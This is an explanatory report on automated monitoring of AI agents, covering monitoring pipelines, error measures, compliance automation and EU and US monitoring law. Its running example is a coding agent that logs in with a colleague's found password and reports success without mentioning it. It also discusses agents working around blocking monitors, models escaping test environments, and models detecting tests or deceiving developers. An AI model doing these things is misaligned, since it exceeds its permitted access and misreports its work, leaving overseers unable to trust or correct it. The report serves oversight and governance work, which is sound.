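# Automated monitoring of AI systems as a governance tool: what monitors can and cannot detect

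## What automated monitoring is and how a monitoring system is built

Automated monitoring of an AI system means using software, called a monitor, to examine records of what the system does in use and flag some of them for a person to review. The monitor is often a second AI model. The monitoring pipeline is the full process, from recording the activity, through automated flagging and filtering, to human review and a response. Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are language models that run in a loop, issue commands and use other software to finish a task with little supervision. Agents now produce more output than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026.

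Software teams were running automated checks on their live systems by about 2008, and later extended them to machine learning. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces that history and defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation, which would include a customer survey. The monitoring that matters for catching a misbehaving agent is narrower, and differs from three related practices.

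### Testing, audits and incident reports

A monitor has to handle whatever users and agents actually do, whereas a tester working before release chooses the tasks and the setting. An audit, usually done by an outsider, examines a system at one point in time and may well examine the monitoring pipeline itself. The line between monitoring and auditing is less settled than this suggests. A participant in a NIST workshop asked what the difference was, and Rao and colleagues list the question as open. Incident reporting starts only after somebody notices that something went wrong, and workshop participants complained that incident tracking relies heavily on what the news happens to cover.

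Testing a model before release is not enough, because the model may behave differently in use. The same model, given the same instruction twice, can act differently each time, and a failure that occurs once in a million sessions will probably not appear in a few thousand test runs. Uses also change after release, as new customers arrive and engineers connect the model to new tools. The model may also be able to tell that it is being tested. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had come to distinguish test settings from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

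OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks, then paused that access after seeing new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI then built new evaluations from those failures. Monitoring therefore supplements testing by supplying some of the failures that new evaluations are built from.

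### One session, from recording to response

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent cannot reach a database it needs. It finds a colleague's password in an old configuration file, logs in with it, fixes the test and reports success without mentioning the password.

The pipeline begins with a transcript, the record of that one session. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), such records can include the instructions, the model's responses, the commands it issued, the computer's output, times and error codes, and sometimes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of this general kind. Later stages cannot recover anything the log leaves out. A monitor's coverage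 is the share of an AI system's activity that reaches it. If the engineer had run the agent on a machine outside the logged platform, the monitor would have had no transcript to examine.

Next, the monitor reads the transcript. If the monitor is a language model, it works from a written description of the behaviour its designers care about, and typically returns a score with a short explanation. A score above a set threshold produces a flag. In this session, the monitor might have to connect two lines among several hundred, one containing a password and a later one showing a log-in under another person's name.

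A flagged transcript may never reach a person. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them, after automated filtering and AI-written summaries have narrowed the set. From the company's flagging rate of one or two transcripts per thousand, Pistillo and colleagues estimate the weekly total at 50 to 100 million. On those figures, people review about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and one in every one to two million overall. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that later filters can discard transcripts that the monitor flagged correctly. The password case could be discarded at this stage if the filtering model assumed that the engineer had permission to use the account.

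If the case has not been dismissed, a reviewer judges whether the behaviour is a real concern. The reviewer may need a fact that is not in the transcript, such as whether the colleague had agreed to share the password. A reviewer who is worried but has no power to stop agents or lock accounts must then escalate the case to someone who does. The response might be to change the password, find out what the agent read in the database, stop similar sessions and turn the episode into a new test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes general options that include logging information, filtering or modifying content, flagging abnormal activity, and triggering a failsafe or a human override.

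### Before the action or after it

The example describes offline monitoring, which checks actions after the agent has carried them out. Real-time monitoring checks an action before it takes effect, so that the system can stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a real-time monitor built to catch models that try to break out of a testing environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

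A monitor that blocks harmful actions has to check each action before it runs, so it must be quick, which favours small and cheap monitors. It also has to decide before it has seen the whole session. The agent has done nothing wrong when it opens the configuration file, and a monitor strict enough to stop it there would also stop a lot of legitimate work. An offline monitor can review the whole session, spend longer on it and use a more expensive model. Staff can also rerun it on old transcripts when they think of a new question, as Anthropic did when it searched records of its recent evaluations for escapes it might have missed.

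The drawback of offline monitoring is delay. Pistillo and colleagues divide this delay into the time from the action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. The run ended 2.5 hours later. Most of the delay came after the person had begun the review, so a faster monitor would have done little to shorten it.

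Pistillo and colleagues point out that blocking monitors generally stop single actions, and that agents can and do keep looking for a way around them at machine speed. More aggressive blocking could stop the repeated attempts, but it would plausibly slow the work down. The choice between blocking and offline checks should probably depend on the kind of harm. An offline check comes too late if a single action could do lasting damage, such as deleting the only copy of some data, but it may still be in time if the harm builds up over many sessions. Some checks fall between the two types. For example, a monitor that examines a proposed change to shared code can run after the agent's session has ended but before the change takes effect.

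### Kinds of monitor

Besides a language model that reads transcripts, there are other monitor designs. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as one that blocks any command to delete a backup. Rules run almost instantly and anyone can inspect them, but they catch only what their authors thought of. A trained classifier is usually a smaller model trained on labelled examples to sort text into harmful and harmless. It handles changes of wording better than a rule does and takes little compute per item, but it tends to do badly on cases unlike its examples.

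A general-purpose language model can take context into account, which the password case requires because the same log-in can be routine or a breach depending on the instruction. It costs more to run, however. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, which is a real concern when both come from the same developer and perhaps had similar training.

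Other classifiers work on a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while producing text, which may carry information that the text does not. A forum post, *Rogue AI agents: is surface level monitoring enough*, reports that OpenAI's newer monitoring includes such classifiers. It also reports that these detectors performed worse in follow-up experiments on larger models and harder tasks.

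Security and network alarms need no access to the model. They respond to an unexpected outside connection or an account active at a strange hour, just as they would with a human intruder. In the password case, an alarm on the database might well have gone off before any transcript monitor did. Statistics over many sessions can reveal a pattern too faint to see in any one of them, such as a slow rise in failed log-ins across thousands of agents. Clio, an Anthropic tool, looks for patterns of use across conversations, though it cannot establish for certain what a user intended. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to study how users respond to a system, in order to find misbehaviour that nobody had thought to list.

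Developers combine these methods. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, describes offline monitoring of coding sessions, monitoring of proposed code changes, security monitoring and a way for outside users to report problems. Layers help to the extent that they fail on different cases. A second language model adds little if it has the same blind spot as the first, and a network alarm is less likely to share that blind spot. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that attacks designed to break each layer in turn can still get through several.

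### NIST's six categories

Catching misbehaving agents is a small part of what people mean by monitoring, as the NIST report AI 800-4 shows. Rao and colleagues sort the field into six categories.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Noticing that a model has gone stale |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Downtime on particular tasks |
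| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | How well people and the system perform together over time |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | A model trying to subvert its own monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Use that breaks the model company's policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Side effects of the system's use |

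The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues say. The stolen password belongs under security, and also under compliance if company policy forbids using another person's account.

To produce the report, staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted categories from 23 papers, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first was for 33 specialists from federal agencies, the second was for 26 from outside government, and the third had 157 attendees. These figures add up to 216, but the appendix gives a total of over 250 participants. The acknowledgements mention about 200 outside experts. Staff expanded the literature to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

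The study describes what practitioners find difficult. It did not test any monitors, so it isn't evidence that any monitor works. Participants talked proportionally more about human factors than the papers did, while the papers dealt more with security. Operational and compliance monitoring had a smaller share in both. The limited coverage of compliance matters for anyone who hopes to use monitoring as a regulatory tool.

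### Who does the monitoring

A developer, the company that trains a model, can record sessions on its own platforms, inspect the model's internal states and retrain it, but it often knows little about what happens on other platforms. Rao and colleagues, quoting an earlier study of company transparency, write that developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and passes the information on.

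The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its work, such as a bank or a hospital. It knows the setting and can tell an odd request from a normal one, but it usually cannot see the model's inner workings. Sometimes it also cannot see all of its staff's AI use, because they may use AI services through personal accounts. With models that anyone can download and run, there may be no central party able to monitor use.

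A regulator is more likely to check a company's monitoring pipeline than to monitor transcripts itself. Companies may be unable to hand over raw logs, since these can contain personal data that the law does not let them share without consent, and an agency that did receive millions of transcripts would need its own pipeline to process them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators working inside a company could examine which flags reach reviewers and how quickly, how many flagged transcripts the filters discard before review, and the incident logs. Such findings can go out of date quickly because companies keep changing how they monitor. NIST's participants asked who should monitor and who must fix problems afterwards, but did not answer either question.

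### The basic error terms

Anyone who checks a pipeline, from inside or outside, needs four quantities. The detection rate is the share of examined harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of examined harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that involve the harmful behaviour. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

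A monitor's detection rate is the share of the harmful sessions it examines that it flags, while its precision is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful. If harmful sessions are rare enough, a monitor can flag nearly all of them and still send reviewers a queue made up almost entirely of harmless ones. Sessions that never reach the monitor reduce its coverage but don't affect its detection rate. The detection rate of the whole pipeline differs from the monitor's because the pipeline also misses harmful sessions that a filter discards or a reviewer mistakenly clears.

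All of these figures except coverage depend on ground truth, a trusted answer to whether a given case was harmful. Rao and colleagues found in the literature that this answer is often late, expensive or unavailable for systems in live use. Carefully reviewing a random sample of flagged sessions gives a fair estimate of precision but no estimate of the detection rate, because the harmful sessions that the monitor missed are among the millions that nobody opened.

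## How monitoring could reduce the work of oversight, and what the law already requires

A company that wants to know how many harmful sessions its monitor misses has to pay people to review unflagged sessions. Regulation adds much more work, because firms must also keep technical files, assess risks, report incidents and answer officials' questions. AI might be able to do much of it. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, define automated compliance as the use of AI to carry out tasks that regulation requires, including monitoring for safety and security incidents. The two legal scholars say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, and their paper is partly an attempt to find terms that both sides could accept.

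### The argument from falling costs

The argument begins with the claim that compliance is expensive. California put the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion. An industry estimate puts the cost of financial crime compliance in the United States and Canada at $61 billion, and one study found that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. The labour figure is the most relevant because it counts staff time that AI might replace, while the two totals presumably also include new systems and changed products. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system. That estimate dates from 2021, three years before the Act became law, so it is a rough guide at best.

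O'Keefe and Frazier next argue that AI can do many compliance tasks. They limit this to work done on a computer, which excludes guarding a data centre. AI systems could attack a model to find its weaknesses, run safety tests, follow changes in the law, write transparency reports and train staff. The evidence about present systems is fairly thin. Compliance professionals report benefits from AI tools and many vendors advertise them, though O'Keefe and Frazier advise scepticism about the vendors. The argument depends mostly on a forecast that AI companies will succeed in building agents that can do an ever wider range of computer work.

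If both claims hold, the cost of meeting any fixed level of regulation should fall as AI improves. Similarly, complying with the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan cost much less than officials first estimated, largely because renewable energy kept getting cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier conclude that AI progress partly offsets the cost of regulating AI, because the progress that makes stricter rules seem necessary also makes them cheaper to follow.

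However, the amount to check can grow even if the level of regulation stays fixed. Marino and Lane argue that AI systems are becoming so large, and change so often, that no team of human experts could assess them in time, whatever the budget. That strengthens the case for automation but weakens the case that total costs will fall. If the cost of monitoring each transcript falls to a tenth while a company's agents produce twenty times as many transcripts, the monitoring bill doubles.

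### Rules that wait for the tools

Even if compliance costs fall, they may fall too late. If a legislature imposes a rule today because it expects AI to make compliance cheap in three years, firms must pay the full price until then. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an automatability trigger, a clause that puts a rule into effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with it.

They illustrate it with a bill that would fine anyone who exports the weights of certain dangerous models without authorisation. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The bill covers models that took more than $10 million of computing to train and that would make it substantially easier or cheaper for a person without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. Judging whether a model fits that description currently takes human experts, whom small firms may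 not be able to afford. The bill would therefore come into force one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool could make the judgement. The tool could wrongly include at most 1% of harmless models and miss at most 1% of dangerous ones. It would also have to cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation, be available to every regulated firm on fair terms, and produce a summary that a person could review. All the numbers are placeholders.

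This differs from the usual way of limiting costs, which is to regulate only the largest developers. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, an amount that cost roughly $100 million when researchers proposed the threshold in 2023. Such a threshold ensures that only rich firms pay, but it does not limit what they pay. A trigger would cap the cost for everyone and give software companies reason to expect a market for compliance tools. In a shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), O'Keefe and Frazier also present it as a political bargain in which people who want regulation agree to wait and, in return, their opponents commit to accepting it later.

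The obvious danger is that the risk could arise before the tool exists. O'Keefe and Frazier reply that a system too weak to automate compliance is probably less dangerous than one that can, at least where the danger grows with general ability. This seems right for some risks but doubtful for their own example. A model could help someone make a pathogen well before anyone had a cheap and accurate test for that kind of help, which is hard to measure. The authors also acknowledge that the sample text doesn't require the Secretary to make a determination, so a hostile administration could delay the rule for years. And a malicious developer could use the tool's scores in training to build the kind of model the bill is meant to control.

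The accuracy condition may be hard to satisfy. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, testers would need to see it catch about 300 of them in a row. They would probably struggle to find that many. They could make variants of a few, but the variants would resemble one another, so catching them would show little about whether the tool could catch a model with a new design. The Secretary would then have to choose between waiting indefinitely and accepting weaker evidence.

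A trigger for a monitoring rule would need different terms. A firm might evaluate a model a few times before release, so a price per evaluation makes sense. Monitoring is continuous, and its cost depends on how much people use the system, so a legislature would have to cap something like the cost per thousand transcripts or as a share of what the firm spends on running the model.

### Approved tools as evidence of compliance

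If a regulator can identify a tool good enough to trigger a rule, it could also reward firms for using that tool. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest several rewards of increasing strength. The regulator might inspect these firms less often, or presume that they complied unless someone showed otherwise. The strongest reward might be a statute that treats proper use of the tool as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits.

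The last option seems unwise for monitoring. If a monitor has a blind spot, people harmed by what it missed could not sue for negligence, and the firm would have less reason to look for the blind spot. With a presumption that a regulator or claimant can rebut, the firm would still have that reason to look. O'Keefe and Frazier would in any case withhold protection from firms that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information, and they want regulators to be confident that the tool produces the intended safety results in real use.

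Marino and Lane show that the condition about information is demanding. They describe an automated inspector that would check at any moment whether an AI system complies with the law. It would need current data on every aspect of the system that bears on compliance, and any data from an outside supplier would have to be verifiable. An inspector with gaps in its data will tend to pass systems that it should fail, because the facts that count against them are missing. Verifying a supplier's data without direct access to them is an open research problem.

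O'Keefe and Frazier compare approved tools to the codes of practice under the AI Act, which companies may rely on to demonstrate compliance. The preamble to the Act's later amendment of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that companies may rely on codes that the European Commission has assessed as adequate, but that the codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. An approved monitoring tool would therefore need a stronger legal status than the codes have now to give the firms using it much protection.

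Regulators could also automate their own work. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine government AI systems that analyse public comments on draft rules, compare many possible versions of a rule, and answer a company's request for guidance almost immediately. The government system could keep the company's confidential information from human officials unless a dispute arose. Such systems could also help with monitoring by sorting the thousands of incident reports an agency might receive. But if the company's monitor and the regulator's were built on the same model and shared its blind spots, both could miss the same problems. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that automating government carries its own risks and that people should keep many of its tasks.

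### Whether costs could fall close to zero

In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, makes a much stronger prediction: AI will make compliance so cheap that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden at all. He reasons that compliance is mostly simpler legal work, and that language models already do legal work well. He argues that AI could at least partly meet each of the AI Act's requirements, including technical documentation, dataset summaries and instructions for users. He also cites a Hamburg trial court, which reasoned that website terms written in ordinary language could count as "machine readable" because language models can now read them.

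Ohm defines compliance burden narrowly, as paperwork, office work and due diligence, including work that takes judgement. He leaves out changes to a firm's behaviour, systems or organisation. If a city bans facial recognition, for example, he does not count the cost to the police of finding other ways to investigate. O'Keefe and Frazier use a broader definition that includes redesigning a product to meet a standard, so some of the disagreement is about what counts as a burden.

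Monitoring doesn't fit neatly into either definition. Writing the annual report on a monitoring pipeline is clearly paperwork, but building the pipeline, keeping the logs and running a second model over every session look more like changes to a system. If they count as changes, Ohm's near-zero figure leaves out most of the cost of monitoring.

Ohm and his critics O'Keefe and Frazier also disagree about how much compliance will still cost after automation. Ohm accepts that running AI agents takes money and energy, that ambiguous rules are hard to automate, and that no firm can fully automate a duty to consult users or put a matter before its board. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be larger. They point out that some safety testing depends on people trying to break a model in ways that other people might, and that a rule could require a developer to wait six months before releasing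 a model's weights, a delay AI cannot shorten. Spending on compliance also leaves a firm with less money for more profitable uses. They further object that even if Ohm is right about where costs will end up, costs have not reached that level yet, and lawmakers have to decide what to require in the meantime.

The recent history of the AI Act gives some support to the more cautious view. The 2026 amendment postponed the main duties on high-risk systems because compliance had become a heavier burden than lawmakers expected. According to the preamble, this happened because technical standards arrived late and member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act relies on. Language models can draft technical files quickly, but this doesn't solve the problem of missing standards.

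Ohm answers readers who doubt that AI is reliable enough for compliance work by arguing that such unreliability would strengthen the case for regulating it. He may be right, but the prediction about costs would then be wrong, because firms would face strict rules and still need people to do the work.

### The work that monitoring can take over

The clearest gain from monitoring is that people have less to read. But at the volumes Anthropic handles, monitoring adds a check that would not otherwise exist, so it saves little money compared with doing nothing.

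Monitoring can also help officials decide what to inspect. An official with time to visit five companies or read forty transcripts will do better with a ranked list than with a random selection, provided that some random checks continue so that they can reveal what the monitor missed. Monitoring can also detect a possible incident sooner, which matters when a legal deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of one. An AI system can then assemble the timeline, find related sessions and draft the report. A person still has to check the draft, because a wrong date or a missing session in a report to a regulator may itself break the law.

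Monitoring does not reduce other parts of the work in the same way. In the earlier example, a coding agent logged in with a colleague's password that it had found in an old file. A monitor can detect the log-in, but somebody has to decide beforehand whether an agent may ever use another person's account. That requires weighing convenience against security, which nobody can settle from the logs. If the engineer insists that the colleague had agreed, somebody has to hear both of them and judge.

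Someone must also be accountable for the outcome. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, a company fined by the AI Office can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice. The AI Office must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file, on agreed terms that protect business secrets. A finding based only on a monitor's score would be hard to defend in this process. The cases that reach people will probably also be harder on average than before, because the monitor will have handled the easy ones. The hours people spend on review may therefore fall by less than the number of cases they review.

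### What monitoring itself costs

Practitioners regard the cost of monitoring as a serious obstacle. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's 2025 workshops named three main costs: computing, specialist staff and human review. Computing costs rise with the length of the task, and participants singled out long agent sessions as expensive. Several said that organisations may avoid monitoring because of the price. One pointed out that a company has no reason to build monitoring until customers want it, since otherwise nobody will pay for the extra feature.

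Specialists are scarce. Participants said it was difficult to hire qualified people and to train existing employees, and one warned that an organisation without enough experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident. The shortage affects regulators too. Rao and colleagues quote earlier research that found many US federal agencies short of the capacity to oversee algorithms. Requiring a person to check the results also makes a system more expensive. The report leaves open, among other questions, how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring.

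Automation helps most with computing costs, assuming models keep getting cheaper for the same ability. It helps less with the other two, at least for now, because the specialists decide whether to trust the automation. Regulation can get in the way of monitoring. One participant complained that internal compliance procedures could take months to approve a field study of a system in use, even when the study was exempt from the rules on research with human subjects.

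### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

Existing law requires less monitoring than these proposals assume. The AI Act's main monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems. These are systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, education and border control, and AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A coding agent inside a software company would normally be in neither group.

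Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and follow how the system performs in use. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to notice anomalies, override an output and stop the system, and the design must help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. An automated monitor could support the people doing this work but could not replace them.

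Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, watch how the system operates, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), which covers systems already on the market, is the article closest to monitoring in the sense used here. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, to check whether the systems still comply. The effort must be proportionate to the risk, but providers can choose the method and need not use an AI monitor. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death, major damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. They must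 generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The 2026 amendment postponed Articles 12, 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The monitoring and incident duties in Articles 72 and 73 belong to a different chapter and formally apply already, because the Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the amendment left that date unchanged except for provisions with dates of their own. But these duties concern only high-risk systems, and lawmakers also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so in practice the duties will probably start to matter in December 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date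 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The amendment also dropped a proposed compulsory template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This lets each provider fit its monitoring to its own organisation, but regulators will find it harder to compare monitoring between companies.

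### The EU's rules for the largest models

Separate duties apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the model against theft and other security threats, and track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025. Enforcement formally began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

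Article 55 does not mention monitors, but it implies some monitoring, because a provider can hardly keep track of serious incidents without looking for them. It sets no minimum coverage or detection rate. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that in November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting incidents involving these models. The final guidance on incidents under Article 73 was still outstanding when FPF wrote.

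The AI Office could use its investigative powers to find out how well a monitor works, even though no rule requires the company to have measured this beforehand. Where the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office usually supervises the system, and the company must report any serious incident in a high-risk system directly to it. The AI Office can order the company to give access to the system and to retain documents. It can also inspect premises, question staff and bring in independent auditors. A company that refuses an inspection can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses.

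### American laws and the White House commitments

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

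The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company must report such an incident, but the deadline starts only when the company discovers it, so the duty is weakest for companies with the weakest monitoring.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

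The federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors might check against, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Whether the companies must show that their monitoring works will depend on those standards.

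| Rule | Records | Monitoring | Reporting | Proof that monitoring works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (mostly from December 2027) | Yes: automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Yes, by provider and deployer; method left open | Yes: serious incidents, usually within 15 days | No set test; the provider must document its monitoring system |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk (in force) | Yes: incidents and testing | Implied by the duty to track incidents | Yes: without undue delay | No; the required testing is of the model |
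| California SB 53 (in force) | Some, mainly the published framework and reports | Implied; the developer describes its own approach | Yes: within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No set test; false statements about risk management are unlawful |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Some, as in California | Implied, as in California | Yes: within 72 hours | No set test |
| White House commitments (voluntary) | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | Depends on the same standards | Depends on the same standards | Possibly, through outside auditors |

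### The gap between keeping records and proving that controls work

The last column has the fewest entries. A company could satisfy most of these rules with a monitor that catches very little, as long as it kept its logs, described its methods honestly and reported the incidents it found. A NIST workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures, and the current rules do little to resolve that concern.

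Regulators could inexpensively test whether a company's records are useful. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes that a regulator pick one recent case in which AI affected the outcome and ask the company to reconstruct it within a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours. The file would show the system's inputs and outputs, which version was running, who reviewed the result and what changed afterwards. Bouzoukas gives the example of a firm that can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart but cannot explain why its AI tool gave a safety complaint low priority. Failing the drill would not prove wrongdoing, but it would show a weakness for the company to fix before a second test.

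A drill of this kind would reveal missing logs and unclear responsibilities, which are common enough to make it worthwhile. A regulator would learn much less about detection, because the drill starts from a case that somebody has already chosen to look at. The regulator could draw the case at random from the raw logs, but harmful sessions are so rare that almost every session drawn would be harmless.

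## Deciding what to detect: events that records cannot settle

The laws described above name harms in broad terms and mostly leave each company to decide what its monitor should look for. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was often unclear what to monitor, and Rao and colleagues found that the problems people raised about compliance monitoring were more about what to look for than how to look for it. Missing logs make this decision harder, but it remains difficult even with a complete record of everything the AI system did.

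### Turning a rule against discrimination into a score

Suppose an employer uses a language model to read job applications and recommend applicants for interview, under a rule that the system must not discriminate. A monitor cannot check compliance with that rule until someone decides which groups the rule protects, which outputs count as treatment, and what comparison would show unequal treatment.

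The simplest approach is to test each transcript by having the monitor flag any session in which the model gives an applicant's sex, age or ethnicity as a reason for its recommendation. A reviewer can check such a flag in a minute, but the test misses much of what the rule is meant to prevent. The model might mark applicants down for a career break, which more women than men have taken, without mentioning sex. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco) describes a similar problem in credit scoring, where a model may rely on postcodes or shopping habits in ways that get around a fairness audit. The test also flags some harmless sessions, such as one where the model cites an applicant's age because the job has a legal minimum.

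The designers could instead compare outcomes between groups. For hiring, Gasser and colleagues list separate measures of accuracy, equal selection rates, and stability across different sets of applicants, and note that these goals often conflict. Suppose the job requires a licence that 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants hold. A system that recommended exactly the licensed applicants would meet the requirement but select men at a higher rate. To equalise the rates, it would have to recommend some people without a licence or reject some who have one. Whether the employer is justified in requiring the licence depends on the job and can't be determined from the applications. A team that picks one of these measures as its test for discrimination takes a position on the legal question, perhaps without noticing.

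Gasser and colleagues would keep several measures so that people can see the conflict and judge it themselves. This seems right, but someone still has to set an alarm threshold for each measure. NIST's participants also warned of the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data is easiest to get. The test on single transcripts is the easiest to run, so companies may treat passing it as compliance with the whole rule.

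Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere faced a harder version of the problem when they tried to measure whether AI assistants disempower their users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a user values or does afterwards, so the researchers scored 1.5 million Claude conversations for disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to these outcomes. One example is a user who has the assistant write every message to a romantic partner and appears to send them unchanged.

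The most common severe form, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. That count includes conversations that harmed no one and leaves out any that misled someone but looked ordinary. Privacy restrictions limited the study to single transcripts, so Sharma and colleagues could not track effects that build up over months, although they expect repeated instances to compound.

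### Events visible in a single transcript

Some rules lose very little when they are converted into events a monitor can detect, because they name actions that the log records. A complete transcript shows whether an agent issued a command to delete a backup, sent a file to an outside address or logged in under another person's name.

Judging content is harder, even when the record contains all the evidence. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used Anthropic's usage-analysis tool to look for errors in the company's safety classifiers. They had a Claude model rate how concerning conversations were, from 1 to 5, then compared the average ratings with the classifiers' flag rates across groups of similar conversations. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

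The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain the kind of personal details that also appear in attempts to track someone. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Better classifiers could fix many of these errors, because the transcripts contain the evidence needed to judge the cases.

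### Patterns across many transcripts

Other harms leave enough evidence to detect only across many transcripts. Suppose the recruitment system recommends 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 240 of 1,000 female applicants. Each decision might look reasonable, but a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 400 times if the system treated both groups alike. With only 100 applicants of each sex, the same gap in rates would arise by chance about one time in three. A small employer might never have enough applicants to detect unequal treatment of this size. Even a large gap would not show whether the system or a real difference in qualifications had caused it.

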